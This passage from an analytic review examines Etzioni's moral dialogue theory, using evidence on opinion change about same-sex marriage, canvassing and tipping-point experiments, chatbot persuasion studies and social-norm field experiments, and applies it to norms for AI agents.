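But generational replacement can't explain all of it. Roughly a third of the adults of 2015 had been children in 1996. Suppose that every one of them supported same-sex marriage in 2015, and that support among everyone older had stayed at 27 percent. Total support would have been

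$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 100 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 27 \approx 51 \text{ percent},$$

which is still 9 points short of the actual figure. Deaths among the oldest, who were the most opposed, would add a few points. If a more realistic three-quarters of the younger group were in favour, the total would be 43 percent, and replacement would account for about half of the 33-point rise. Many older people must therefore have changed their minds. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* likewise concludes that the two trends reinforced each other.

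The part of the rise that came from young people replacing older generations may be as much a result of moral dialogue as the rest, because young people formed their views while their parents, their teachers and people on their favourite television programmes were arguing about the subject.

The effect of contact with gay people is harder to separate from the effect of dialogue. A father may drop his objections after his daughter comes out without ever having been persuaded by an argument about equality, but Etzioni could still count their talk as one of his local conversations. Surveys can't easily show whether contact or sympathy came first, because gay people are more likely to come out to those they expect to be sympathetic.

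Television may have provided a weaker form of contact. The Society Pages, a sociology website, suggests that familiar gay characters softened some people's opposition. Etzioni cites a 2012 poll in which 27 percent of those who had come to support same-sex marriage in the previous decade said they had done so after watching shows such as *Modern Family*. But people often misjudge what changed their minds.

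Legal change could have shaped opinion as well as followed it. Once same-sex couples in some states had married without visible harm, opponents elsewhere lost one of their arguments. The Supreme Court's ruling had no obvious immediate effect. Support was 60 percent in May 2015, 58 percent in July (two weeks after the ruling), and 61 percent a year later. But a national poll cannot show what would have happened without the ruling, and experiments on court rulings are better suited to that question.

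The role of law in Etzioni's theory is also unclear. He says that agreement often comes before legislation, yet in his main example a change in one state's law set off the national dialogue. If a legal change can count as the starter, the dramatisation or the closure of a dialogue, almost any history will fit the stages.

People may take their views from political leaders. *Moral Dialogs and Public Opinion Research* (2018), a response to Etzioni, asks how far moral dialogues belong to elites rather than ordinary citizens, and whether they are political discussions at all.

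President Obama's announcement in May 2012 that he supported same-sex marriage is a poor example of a leader changing people's minds. Statements on blogs about the subject rose by more than 60 percent, but support in Gallup's polls hardly moved. It was 53 percent a year before the announcement, 50 percent just before it, and 53 percent again that November.

The years since 2022 offer better evidence of leaders' influence. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support among Republicans fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent in 2026, while support among Democrats stayed at 87 percent. The fall came as conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programmes. It would be odd for one national conversation to move only one party's supporters so far. Perhaps Republicans and Democrats now have separate conversations, or some tolerant Republicans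 have stopped calling themselves Republicans.

Support for same-sex marriage may be falling among independents as well as Republicans. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* put independents' support at 76 percent in 2025, and a year later it was 67 percent. One poll of about 1,000 people could exaggerate such a drop.

### Can the theory predict anything?

Etzioni chose the case of same-sex marriage already knowing that opinion on it had changed. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, notes that most American attitudes are fairly stable over time and calls the trajectory of same-sex marriage "extraordinary". A theory that fits this case might therefore not apply to many others.

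Etzioni admits that many dialogues fail. A 1947 declaration called for a world government, but the discussion gradually ended. Arguments about inequality start, fade and start again. But he cannot tell in advance which dialogues will succeed, because he identifies a dialogue starter by what follows it. He counts Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* (1949) as a false start and Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique* (1963) as a true one because only Friedan's book led to a national dialogue.

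Etzioni suggests that Americans were ready for Friedan because many women had worked in factories during the Second World War. This can't be the whole explanation, because those women had already done factory work when de Beauvoir's book appeared. Etzioni says that finding the conditions for a take-off would require a major study. Researchers could collect every moral brief published in a given year, predict which ones will take off, and check the predictions 20 years later.

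Closure is also uncertain. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that lawmakers in at least 11 states recently introduced bills calling for a ban on same-sex marriage. Most made little progress, though Idaho's House passed a resolution asking the Supreme Court to undo its 2015 decision legalizing it. Support remains at 65 percent, above the level that Etzioni treated as closure. But most supporters of one major party disagree, so it is debatable whether the country has a shared moral understanding or only a majority. Etzioni requires a "sufficient number" of people to change their positions but never says how many.

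### Power and immoral agreement

Etzioni knows that people don't enter a dialogue as equals. Some own newspapers and others have no internet connection, and powerful people can block a change that most of the public wants. He leaves these differences in power for later research. Schumaker considers the framework incomplete without them, because they affect which of several competing values will prevail.

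In reply, Etzioni suggests that moral dialogue favours the less privileged more than other kinds of politics do. People without money or office can still appeal to values, and he thinks the movements for civil rights and women's rights succeeded largely in this way. He calls this a hypothesis that nobody has studied. His evidence for it has the same weakness as his main example, because these are movements that won. Powerful people can also appeal to values, as the supporters of the Defense of Marriage Act successfully did.

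A society may also agree on something terrible. Most Americans once considered racial segregation fair under the slogan "separate but equal", which the Supreme Court endorsed in 1896. Etzioni fully accepts this point, saying that his theory describes how people come to agree on what is moral, and that the result may still be immoral by the standards of the Bible, Kant or utilitarianism. He thinks anyone who objects should try to change it through further dialogue.

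This answer means that the theory gives no basis for deciding whether to act on the result. A developer who trained an AI system on the moral views of most Americans in 1996 would have produced one that opposed same-sex marriage. Anyone who thinks that would have been a mistake needs a reason other than the majority's later change of mind.

### What the Etzionis proposed for AI

Etzioni also wrote about AI with his son Oren, a computer scientist. Their proposal gives the views a society reaches through dialogue a smaller role in guiding machines than his theory might lead readers to expect.

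Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, divide a community's values into those it enforces by law, such as the bans on murder and theft, and those it leaves to each person, such as whether to give to charity or donate an organ. They argue that an AI system should follow the law on the first kind and its user's choices on the second.

To keep AI systems within the law, they proposed "AI Guardians", separate AI programs that supervise the ones doing the work. They thought this necessary because AI systems keep learning after release, and no human could check every change as it happens. For example, a driverless car might learn to speed by copying other cars, and a guardian program would correct it. Humans would keep the final say and be able to switch off both kinds of program.

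For personal values, they proposed an "ethics bot", a program that infers its owner's moral preferences from records of her behaviour. If an owner buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and gives money to an environmental charity, the bot would set her driverless car to choose cleaner fuel and turn off its engine at stops. The closest thing in use at the time was the Nest thermostat, which monitored a household for a week and then set the temperature to suit its members.

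Etzioni and Etzioni arrived at this idea by rejecting others. In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they argue that any moral philosophy programmed into a car would sometimes produce results that many people find unacceptable. They argue that letting owners choose their own settings wouldn't work either, because most people keep the defaults, and that a car that learned from millions of drivers would pick up "what is common" rather than what is ethical. They cite an experiment in which most people wanted driverless cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but wanted to be protected in their own car.

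They did not expect ethics bots and the law to cover every case. In a rare emergency that neither covered, the car would choose at random whom to harm, and no-fault insurance would compensate the victim. Humans would update the law or the bot if such cases recurred.

Their objection to learning from the crowd also applies to learning from one owner, because his records show what he usually does, not what he thinks is right. A man who clicks "accept" on every pop-up may be in a hurry, but an ethics bot might conclude that he doesn't mind an AI agent buying flights without asking him. Similarly, a woman may buy the cheapest fuel because she can't afford anything else.

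The Etzionis answer that the bot decides only those matters that society has judged harmless enough to leave unregulated, so a bad habit can't do much damage. This is reasonable for thermostats and for most driving, which the law has regulated for a century. It is less convincing for new technology, because a legislature may not have considered whether an AI agent must ask before spending a month's rent.

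The division into law and personal choice also leaves out much of Etzioni's own theory. He thought a society depends mainly on moral views people share and follow voluntarily. The Etzionis acknowledge that neighbours praise and shame each other over matters the law leaves open, but the bot consults only its owner's record. If Americans came to agree that agents should ask before buying, the agents would follow that norm only after a legislature acted or their owners' recorded behaviour changed. An owner who leaves all the shopping to an agent may produce very little new behaviour for the bot to read. A collective constitution could be quicker, because a developer can write the shared view directly into the agent's rules.

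## Local conversations: how minds change and how change spreads

Etzioni's theory holds only if conversations change people's minds and those changes spread to people who took no part in the conversations. Political scientists have tested whether conversations change minds in randomised experiments on voters' doorsteps. The evidence on how change spreads is thinner and comes mostly from mathematical models and from small groups playing a game for money.

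### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The open-ended, personal conversations that campaigners used in Maine are called deep canvassing. The journal *Science* published the best-known early study of such conversations in 2014 and retracted it within months, after the first author admitted falsifying some details, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016). The study had reported that one short conversation could have a lasting effect on opinions about gay marriage. Two political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, had found the problems when they tried to repeat it.

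Broockman and Kalla (*Durably reducing transphobia*, 2016) then ran their own experiment in Miami, on attitudes to transgender people. They invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey seemingly unrelated to canvassing, and 1,825 responded. They randomly assigned half of the respondents to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. Canvassers knocked on their doors, and 501 people came to talk.

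The chat about recycling was a placebo. People who open the door to strangers may be friendlier than people who don't, so comparing them with everyone else would be unfair. The placebo let the researchers compare only people who had opened the door.

The main conversation lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters what they thought of a local law against discrimination and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. The canvassers then asked voters to describe a time when other people had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's lives.

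Afterwards, these voters felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people than the placebo group did, on a survey question called a feeling thermometer. By comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the groups was still there three months later. It appeared among both Democrats and Republicans, and whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

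The effect on support for the law is less clear. Three days and three weeks after the conversations, the two groups supported it equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group didn't know the word "transgender", so from the sixth week they defined it in the question. Support for the law was then 0.36 points higher in the canvassed group, on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers had registered the change in wording before running that survey, which makes the result more credible. But the canvassers had also explained the word, so the episode shows how easily researchers can mistake a difference in knowledge for a difference in values when they interpret a survey.

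Even people whose feelings became warmer may have applied a value they already held rather than acquired a new one. A voter who remembers a boss mocking his accent may only have realised that his belief in fair treatment applied to people he had not been thinking about.

### Stories, arguments and listening

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested which part of the conversation mattered. In three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places. This table gives the effects, and the one from Miami, in standard deviations of the overall attitude score.

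| Topic | What canvassers did, besides giving arguments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people (Miami) | Swapped stories and showed a video | 0.16 |
| Unauthorised immigrants | Swapped stories | 0.08 |
| Unauthorised immigrants | Nothing else | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Transgender people | Swapped stories and showed a video of others' stories | 0.08 |
| Transgender people | Showed the video only | 0.08 |
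| Transgender people | Swapped stories by phone | 0.04 |

An effect of 0.08 is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the placebo group to about the 53rd percentile. These averages include people who ended the conversation almost at once. Among those who got as far as giving their opinion on immigration, the estimate was 0.12. Voters strongly supported 33 percent of the pro-immigrant policies after the full conversation, compared with 29 percent in the placebo group.

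However, the effect had not disappeared by the final survey on immigration, about four and a half months after the average conversation. In the meantime, President Trump had repeatedly warned voters during the 2018 election campaign about a caravan of migrants heading for the border.

Arguments alone had no measurable effect on attitudes to immigrants. Kalla and Broockman think that people resist arguments because giving in would mean admitting a mistake. A story, such as a canvasser's account of an immigrant she knows, is harder to argue with. In return, canvassers asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion, and avoided criticising anything the voters said.

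However, the conversations with stories averaged 11 minutes and those without averaged 5, so the extra time might have helped. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations were no more effective in their second experiment.

The comparison also couldn't separate telling stories from listening without judgement, because canvassers did both or neither. *Listen for a change?* (2025) tested them separately in video conversations about unauthorised immigration between trained canvassers and 1,485 Americans. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a story about an immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice, and the effect was still there five weeks later. Listening this way made people like the canvasser more and think harder about the conversation, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

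This suggests that hearing about another person's experience matters most. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, call this "perspective-getting" and report evidence for it. Listening may still matter on a doorstep, because a voter who feels judged can close the door, whereas the people on the video calls had agreed to talk.

All of these experiments tried to increase sympathy for a group of people. The question of whether an AI agent should ask before paying isn't about such a group, though agents that don't ask may harm people. A story about a pensioner whose agent spent her savings might change minds in the same way. But it would be a poor guide to how often agents do this, and listeners who found it hard to argue with would find it just as hard if it were misleading.

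### When one person makes the difference

A conversation that changes one mind in 25 can still matter if that person's behaviour affects other people's. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much this can depend on a single individual. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person joins in.

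He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with threshold 1. Those two set off the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet newspapers would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

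More generally, if $r(t)$ is the proportion of people who have joined by time $t$, and $F(x)$ is the proportion whose threshold is $x$ or less, then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)].$$

People stop joining when everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. Suppose thresholds follow a normal distribution with an average of 25 percent. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, about 1 percent of people eventually join. If it is 15 points, almost everyone does. The average person is equally cautious in both crowds, but the more varied crowd has enough bold people to get the others to join. A society that disagrees widely about AI might therefore change its habits faster than one in which everybody is mildly cautious.

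The model could explain why Etzioni can't predict which moral dialogues will take off. When Simone de Beauvoir's book appeared, the public's thresholds may have had a gap that had closed by the time Betty Friedan's came out. But nobody measured those thresholds, so the model only shows that two similar publics could have reacted very differently.

Real people are also less mechanical than Granovetter's rioters. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let each person act a little unpredictably. If $T$ is someone's threshold and $L$ is the percentage of the group already taking part, the probability that this person takes part is

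$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m(T-L)}},$$

where a smaller $m$ means more randomness. In the crowd that stalled, one person has acted and two people have a threshold of 2. With $m = 0.2$, one of the values that Macy and Evtushenko used, each of them has a 45 percent chance of acting anyway. The chance that at least one does so is about 70 percent, and people with slightly higher thresholds may act too. The gap therefore rarely stops the riot for long.

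Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability from Granovetter's model, especially in large groups. It also let some groups start without anyone whose threshold was 0. If they are right, whether a country changes its habits may depend less on one person's absence than the original example implies.

Neither version explains where thresholds come from. Granovetter takes people's preferences as given and studies only the collective behaviour they produce. In his model, 100 companies could, one after another, make their AI agents ask users before paying, without any manager coming to care more about users' control over their money. Each company would only be responding to how many others had done it.

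### Why one friend is rarely enough

In Granovetter's example, every rioter can see what everyone else in the square is doing. Most people see only what their friends, colleagues and neighbours do, so whether action spreads depends partly on who knows whom. Someone who would act after seeing two others do so will wait if the only two who have acted are strangers to her.

Diseases and most news can spread through a single contact. Researchers call behaviour a "complex contagion" if it spreads only when people see several others adopt it. Norms usually spread this way. A woman who hears from one friend that it is rude to let an AI agent reply to personal messages may think the friend is fussy. If three friends say it, she may start to worry what people think of her own messages.

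In a simple model, everyone in a large circle knows the two nearest people on each side and will adopt a new norm once two acquaintances have done so. If two neighbours adopt it, the next person along knows both of them and adopts it too. The person after that then also knows two adopters, and the norm spreads around the whole circle.

If each person still had four acquaintances, but chosen at random from a town of 10,000, news would travel much faster because those acquaintances would live in different parts of town. However, the first two adopters would almost certainly have no acquaintance in common, so the norm would spread no further.

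In an experiment the sociologist Damon Centola published in 2010, people could sign up for an online health forum after their contacts did. Sign-ups spread further through tightly clustered networks than through random ones.

This supports Etzioni's doubt that a speech can replace local conversation. A television report about a runaway AI agent may reach millions of people once. When an office changes its view of what is acceptable, fewer people hear about it, but each hears it from several colleagues whose opinions matter to them.

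### A quarter of the group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) later tested how large a determined minority must be to overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each chose a name for it. They earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, but every group soon settled on one name.

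The researchers then added people who were told to use the same new name every time. Where this committed minority made up less than 25 percent of the group, it failed, and on average only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. Where it made up between 25 and 31 percent, most of the others switched. The largest minority to fail was 21 percent and the smallest to succeed was 25 percent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

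A simple calculation helps explain why such a small difference matters. Suppose people remember their last 12 partners and use whichever name most of them used. If 15 percent of partners use the new name, the chance that at least 7 of the last 12 used it is about 1 in 1,500. If 25 percent use it, the chance is about 1 in 70. Anyone who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else. When the minority is smaller, switches are so rare that people who switch go back to the old name before others follow them.

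The result comes from ten groups, and the convention, a name for a face, had no moral content. Participants also lost money whenever they failed to match. Centola and colleagues say that they don't expect 25 percent to be a universal figure, and that emotional attachment to an old convention could make people resist change. When they added a bias towards the old convention to their mathematical model, the minority had to be only slightly larger, but they didn't test this in an experiment with people who cared about the convention.

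The experiment also had no committed minority on the other side. Opponents of same-sex marriage, by contrast, did not switch just because they kept meeting supporters. Gallup found 27 percent support in 1996, already above the experiment's tipping point, but support did not pass half until about 2011. The comparison is rough, because most of those supporters were probably less committed than the people in the experiment who were told never to give way. Still, it is a reason not to claim that a campaign needs to win over only a quarter of the public.

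An AI norm could resemble the naming game if it is mostly a matter of coordination. For example, AI agents that trade with each other need a common signal that a person has approved a purchase, and it hardly matters which signal they use. Whether they should need approval is not mainly a coordination question, because some companies would profit if it weren't required.

### Settled adults and like-minded friends

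Most adults' attitudes show little lasting change. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined whether people revise their views throughout life, keeping each revision until the next, or whether adults have settled views and give answers that vary around them from one interview to another.

Interviewing the same people three times can help distinguish lasting changes of mind from temporary shifts around a settled view. If changes last, a person's third answer should be closer to her second than to her first, but if her view is settled, it should be about equally close to both. Kiley and Vaisey found that the settled-view explanation fitted better for most questions.

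This agrees with what happened after America in One Room, where participants' opinions moved over a weekend and had mostly moved back by the following summer. It is harder to reconcile with the rise in support for same-sex marriage, which was too large for generational replacement alone to explain. Perhaps settled views change only when the people around someone keep pushing in the same direction for years. We could learn little about that from a single conversation, or from a single survey taken soon after it.

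Friends may also push people further in the direction they already lean. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie asked small groups in two Colorado cities to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups in liberal Boulder became more liberal and groups in conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative, a shift researchers call group polarisation. Members of each group also agreed with each other more afterwards. One likely cause of the polarisation is that people in a like-minded group mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour.

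Deliberative polls try to keep groups from becoming more extreme by using mixed groups, balanced briefings and moderators, none of which friends have when they talk at dinner. The close-knit groups that help a norm spread are therefore also the most likely to make their members more extreme. Software developers might agree that confirmation screens are an insult to users, while a group of retired people agrees that AI agents should never access a bank account. Both groups would have had a moral dialogue, but society would be further from a shared moral understanding.

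### Chatbots as persuaders

Etzioni's local conversations were between people, but hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Chatbots can be very persuasive. Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations with AI could shift voters' preferences. Other experiments have used AI to talk people both out of and into believing conspiracy theories.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

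The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. They had helped to choose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, professional canvassers by 6.9, and people recruited at random from a survey site by 4.7. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

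The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can produce. They wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was closely related to how far people's opinions moved. There were about 37 in conversations with the unrestricted AI and 12 with the restricted AI.

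Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. The AI systems varied widely in accuracy, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less so. How well informed people are after talking to a chatbot may therefore depend heavily on which one they use.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI system gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

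The choice of topics may explain why lists of facts worked well here when arguments alone had failed on American doorsteps. Debaters had picked policies on which they expected to persuade people, whereas Kalla and Broockman chose a subject on which they expected strong resistance. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who said they relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weaker evidence than if the approaches had been assigned at random.

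Most of the effect then faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same positions. Among these people, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

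One conversation with a chatbot therefore leaves most adults' views roughly unchanged, as Kiley and Vaisey's results would predict. But many people talk to a chatbot every day, and nobody yet knows whether the small lasting effects would add up over hundreds of conversations or whether later conversations would have less effect.

These experiments measured opinions on policy, and there is less evidence on moral views. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett as showing that AI can change people's moral stance. Its title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, suggests that this influence has limits.

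### When the system under judgement joins the debate

Suppose a company asks its users whether its AI agent should need approval before every payment, and many of them have already discussed the question with the company's chatbot. If the chatbot tended to mention convenience first and fraud last, the users' answers would partly reflect that emphasis. The company could then write the survey results into a collective constitution and train its next model on it, and that model would talk to the same users.

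This can happen without anyone planning it. A chatbot might favour one answer because of its training data, or because users gave higher ratings to cheerful replies. But a company could also do it deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for, which would give developers influence even if everyone had equal access to the models. In the experiments, though, the researchers told the AI systems what to argue, so the results show how persuasive chatbots can be when instructed to persuade, but not how much they change users' views in ordinary use.

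If organisers let participants consult a one-sided chatbot just before the final questionnaire, the chatbot could easily influence their answers more than the discussion did. The biggest effect of deliberation in Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots was equivalent to 11.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI system instructed to persuade moved opinion by slightly more than that in 14 minutes.

Chatbots also make it harder to judge how many people have independently reached a view. Someone who hears the same opinion from three colleagues usually treats it as three separate judgements. If all three got it from the same chatbot, it is closer to one judgement. In a complex contagion, this could start a change that three people thinking independently would not have started.

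An organisation could go further and use AI to run accounts that pose as people. Centola and colleagues already worried about governments doing this with paid human commenters. Ten automated accounts would make up a quarter of an online forum that had 30 real members, and they could keep posting the same view indefinitely. The attempt might still fail, since the members would earn nothing by agreeing and some might care deeply about the issue. But it would be much cheaper than when each account needed a person.

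Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. Labels therefore don't seem to provide much protection, though people may still dismiss arguments that they know come from a machine.

AI persuasion could also help groups with little money. A small consumer group could use it to answer thousands of people's questions about AI agents, which it could never afford to pay staff to do. For that to improve the debate, the group would need access to a model that will criticise its own developer's products.

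Anyone who surveys the public about AI could test whether chatbots influence the answers by randomly assigning people to discuss the question beforehand with one company's chatbot, a rival's, or none. Asking again some months later would show how much of any difference was temporary. Comparing heavy users with people who never use chatbots would be easier but much less informative, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

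## Public focal points: how events and rulings coordinate norms

A conversation reaches a few people at a time, and they rarely know what people are saying in other conversations. A Supreme Court ruling reaches millions of people on the same day, and most of them know that the others have heard about it too. This shared knowledge can change how people behave even if the ruling persuades nobody.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon, because they thought the other person would probably think of it too. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. A publicly known event, statement or rule can also serve as a focal point.

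Michael Chwe, a political scientist, argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public events help people coordinate by creating common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose every employee in an office privately receives a note saying most of the staff dislike the dress code. Each may still wear a tie, thinking nobody else has seen the note. If a manager reads the note out at a staff meeting, everyone sees that the others have heard it, and they may stop wearing ties.

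### A model of switching

Suppose that companies' AI agents pay for things without asking, and that the companies are considering a new norm under which agents ask first. Each company prefers to do what the others do, because an agent that behaves unusually will confuse its users. Let $p$ be the share of other companies that a company expects to follow the new norm. Following the new norm pays $ap$ and following the old one pays $b(1-p)$, so the company switches when

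$$ap > b(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the threshold is 0.4. Every company would be better off if all agents asked (a payoff of 3) than if none did (2). But a company that expects only 25 percent of the others to ask would get 0.75 from asking and 1.5 from not asking, so it keeps the old norm.

Then a judge, in a widely reported case against a single company, calls an unapproved purchase unreasonable. The ruling doesn't bind anyone else, but every company now expects 45 percent of the others to ask. Asking has a payoff of 1.35 and not asking has a payoff of 1.1, so they all switch. The values of $a$ and $b$, which represent what the companies care about, haven't changed. If the ruling had raised expectations only to 38 percent, no company would have switched, and a researcher who looked only at behaviour would have concluded that the ruling had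 no effect.

A change in values could have produced the same result. If the companies had come to care more about asking, so that $a$ rose from 3 to 7, the threshold would have fallen to about 0.22 and they would have switched without any ruling. Someone who saw only the switch couldn't tell whether a ruling or a change in values had caused it.

The model also leaves out conviction. Some people would follow a norm even if nobody else did, and others would hate to follow it in any company. If following the new norm brings someone an extra payoff of $c$ whatever the others do, her threshold becomes

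$$\frac{b-c}{a+b}.$$

With $c = 1$ she switches once she expects 20 percent of others to do so. With $c = -1$ she needs to expect 60 percent, so the judge's remark would not make her switch. If $c$ is below −3, she will not switch even if everyone else does.

### A soap opera in public and in private

A 2013 experiment tested whether people react differently to a message when they know their neighbours are hearing it too. It took place in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in southern Mexico, with help from UNESCO's Mexico office. The message was a 57-minute audio drama about a loving husband who becomes violent. Its script described the villagers themselves as believing that beating women is wrong.

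The village had a loudspeaker on the roof of its town hall, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching some houses. The research team gave randomly chosen households in the areas without sound a CD of the drama to play at home. It invited randomly chosen households in the areas the sound reached to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall.

Over the next few days, the team interviewed 340 people. Those invited to the cafeteria were 0.65 standard deviations more likely than those given the CD to think the community saw violence against women as a serious problem. They were also 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group. The CD had no detectable effect compared with hearing nothing.

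Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria. The organisers did not allow conversation during the broadcast, so discussion in the room can't explain the result, though people may have talked afterwards. People in uninvited households within range of the loudspeaker also perceived more rejection of violence by others, but the evidence that their own attitudes and actions changed was weaker.

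Perceived norms changed here, and so did behaviour, if giving a signature counts as behaviour. It's less clear whether values changed. People invited to the cafeteria were 16 points more likely to say they would teach a child that housework is as much a man's job as a woman's, which does express a value. But the team tried to measure personal beliefs by asking whether violence against women happens in the village, and people could change their answer to that without changing their values. The team also couldn't randomise who lived within range of the loudspeaker. Households in the two areas were similar in their recorded characteristics, but might have differed in others.

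The public broadcast also made people invited to the cafeteria more pessimistic about how the next generation of men would treat women. Perhaps they concluded that violence must be common if so many neighbours considered it a serious problem.

### Men who misjudged their neighbours

People can also follow a norm that most of them privately reject. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. They gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in groups of 30, with each group drawn from the same part of Riyadh. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many in their own group had agreed, even though they knew roughly half of the other members and could earn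 money for a good guess.

The researchers then told half of the men the true number. Each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask whether their wives had looked for work.

In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. It told a random selection of them that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. The table shows the results of both experiments, in percent.

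| Outcome | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the app | 23 | 32 |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 6 | 16 |
| Wife had an interview for one | 1 | 6 |
| Woman chose the job in the malls | 18 | 33 |
| Woman turned up for it | 15 | 26 |

The information changed perceived norms and behaviour. Months later, men who had received it still believed that more of their neighbours supported women working, but there was no significant difference in whether their wives had a job outside the home.

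Most of the men already supported women working, so their values did not need to change. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask for the men's opinions again, so they can't rule out that some opponents changed their minds. Sign-ups rose by about 11 points among the men who had been opposed, but there were only 65 of them and the result wasn't significant.

A private correction worked in Riyadh, but a CD heard in private had no effect in Mexico. This may be partly because the Saudi men saw a count of real answers from men they knew, while the Mexican villagers heard a claim about their neighbours in a work of fiction. The decisions also differed. A man who signs his wife up for an app only has to believe that his neighbours won't think less of him. Someone who wants to confront a violent neighbour may need others to join in, and so has to believe that they also know such action has support. *Mutual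 Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* (Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that private corrections may fail if people think everyone else is still mistaken.

The Saudi misperception seems to have lasted because people didn't talk about the subject. In another national survey, many men said they rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives, and they misjudged the majority view badly, while those who often discussed it were nearly right. Etzioni's local conversations might therefore change a perceived norm without persuading anybody, by letting people find out what their friends already think.

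### Pupils whom others watch

Some people's behaviour is more public than others'. In *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow describe an experiment in 56 American schools with 24,191 pupils. They encouraged a small group of pupils in each of several randomly chosen schools to take a public stand against the kinds of conflict common there. Some groups happened to include more "social referents", pupils who attract an unusual amount of attention from their peers.

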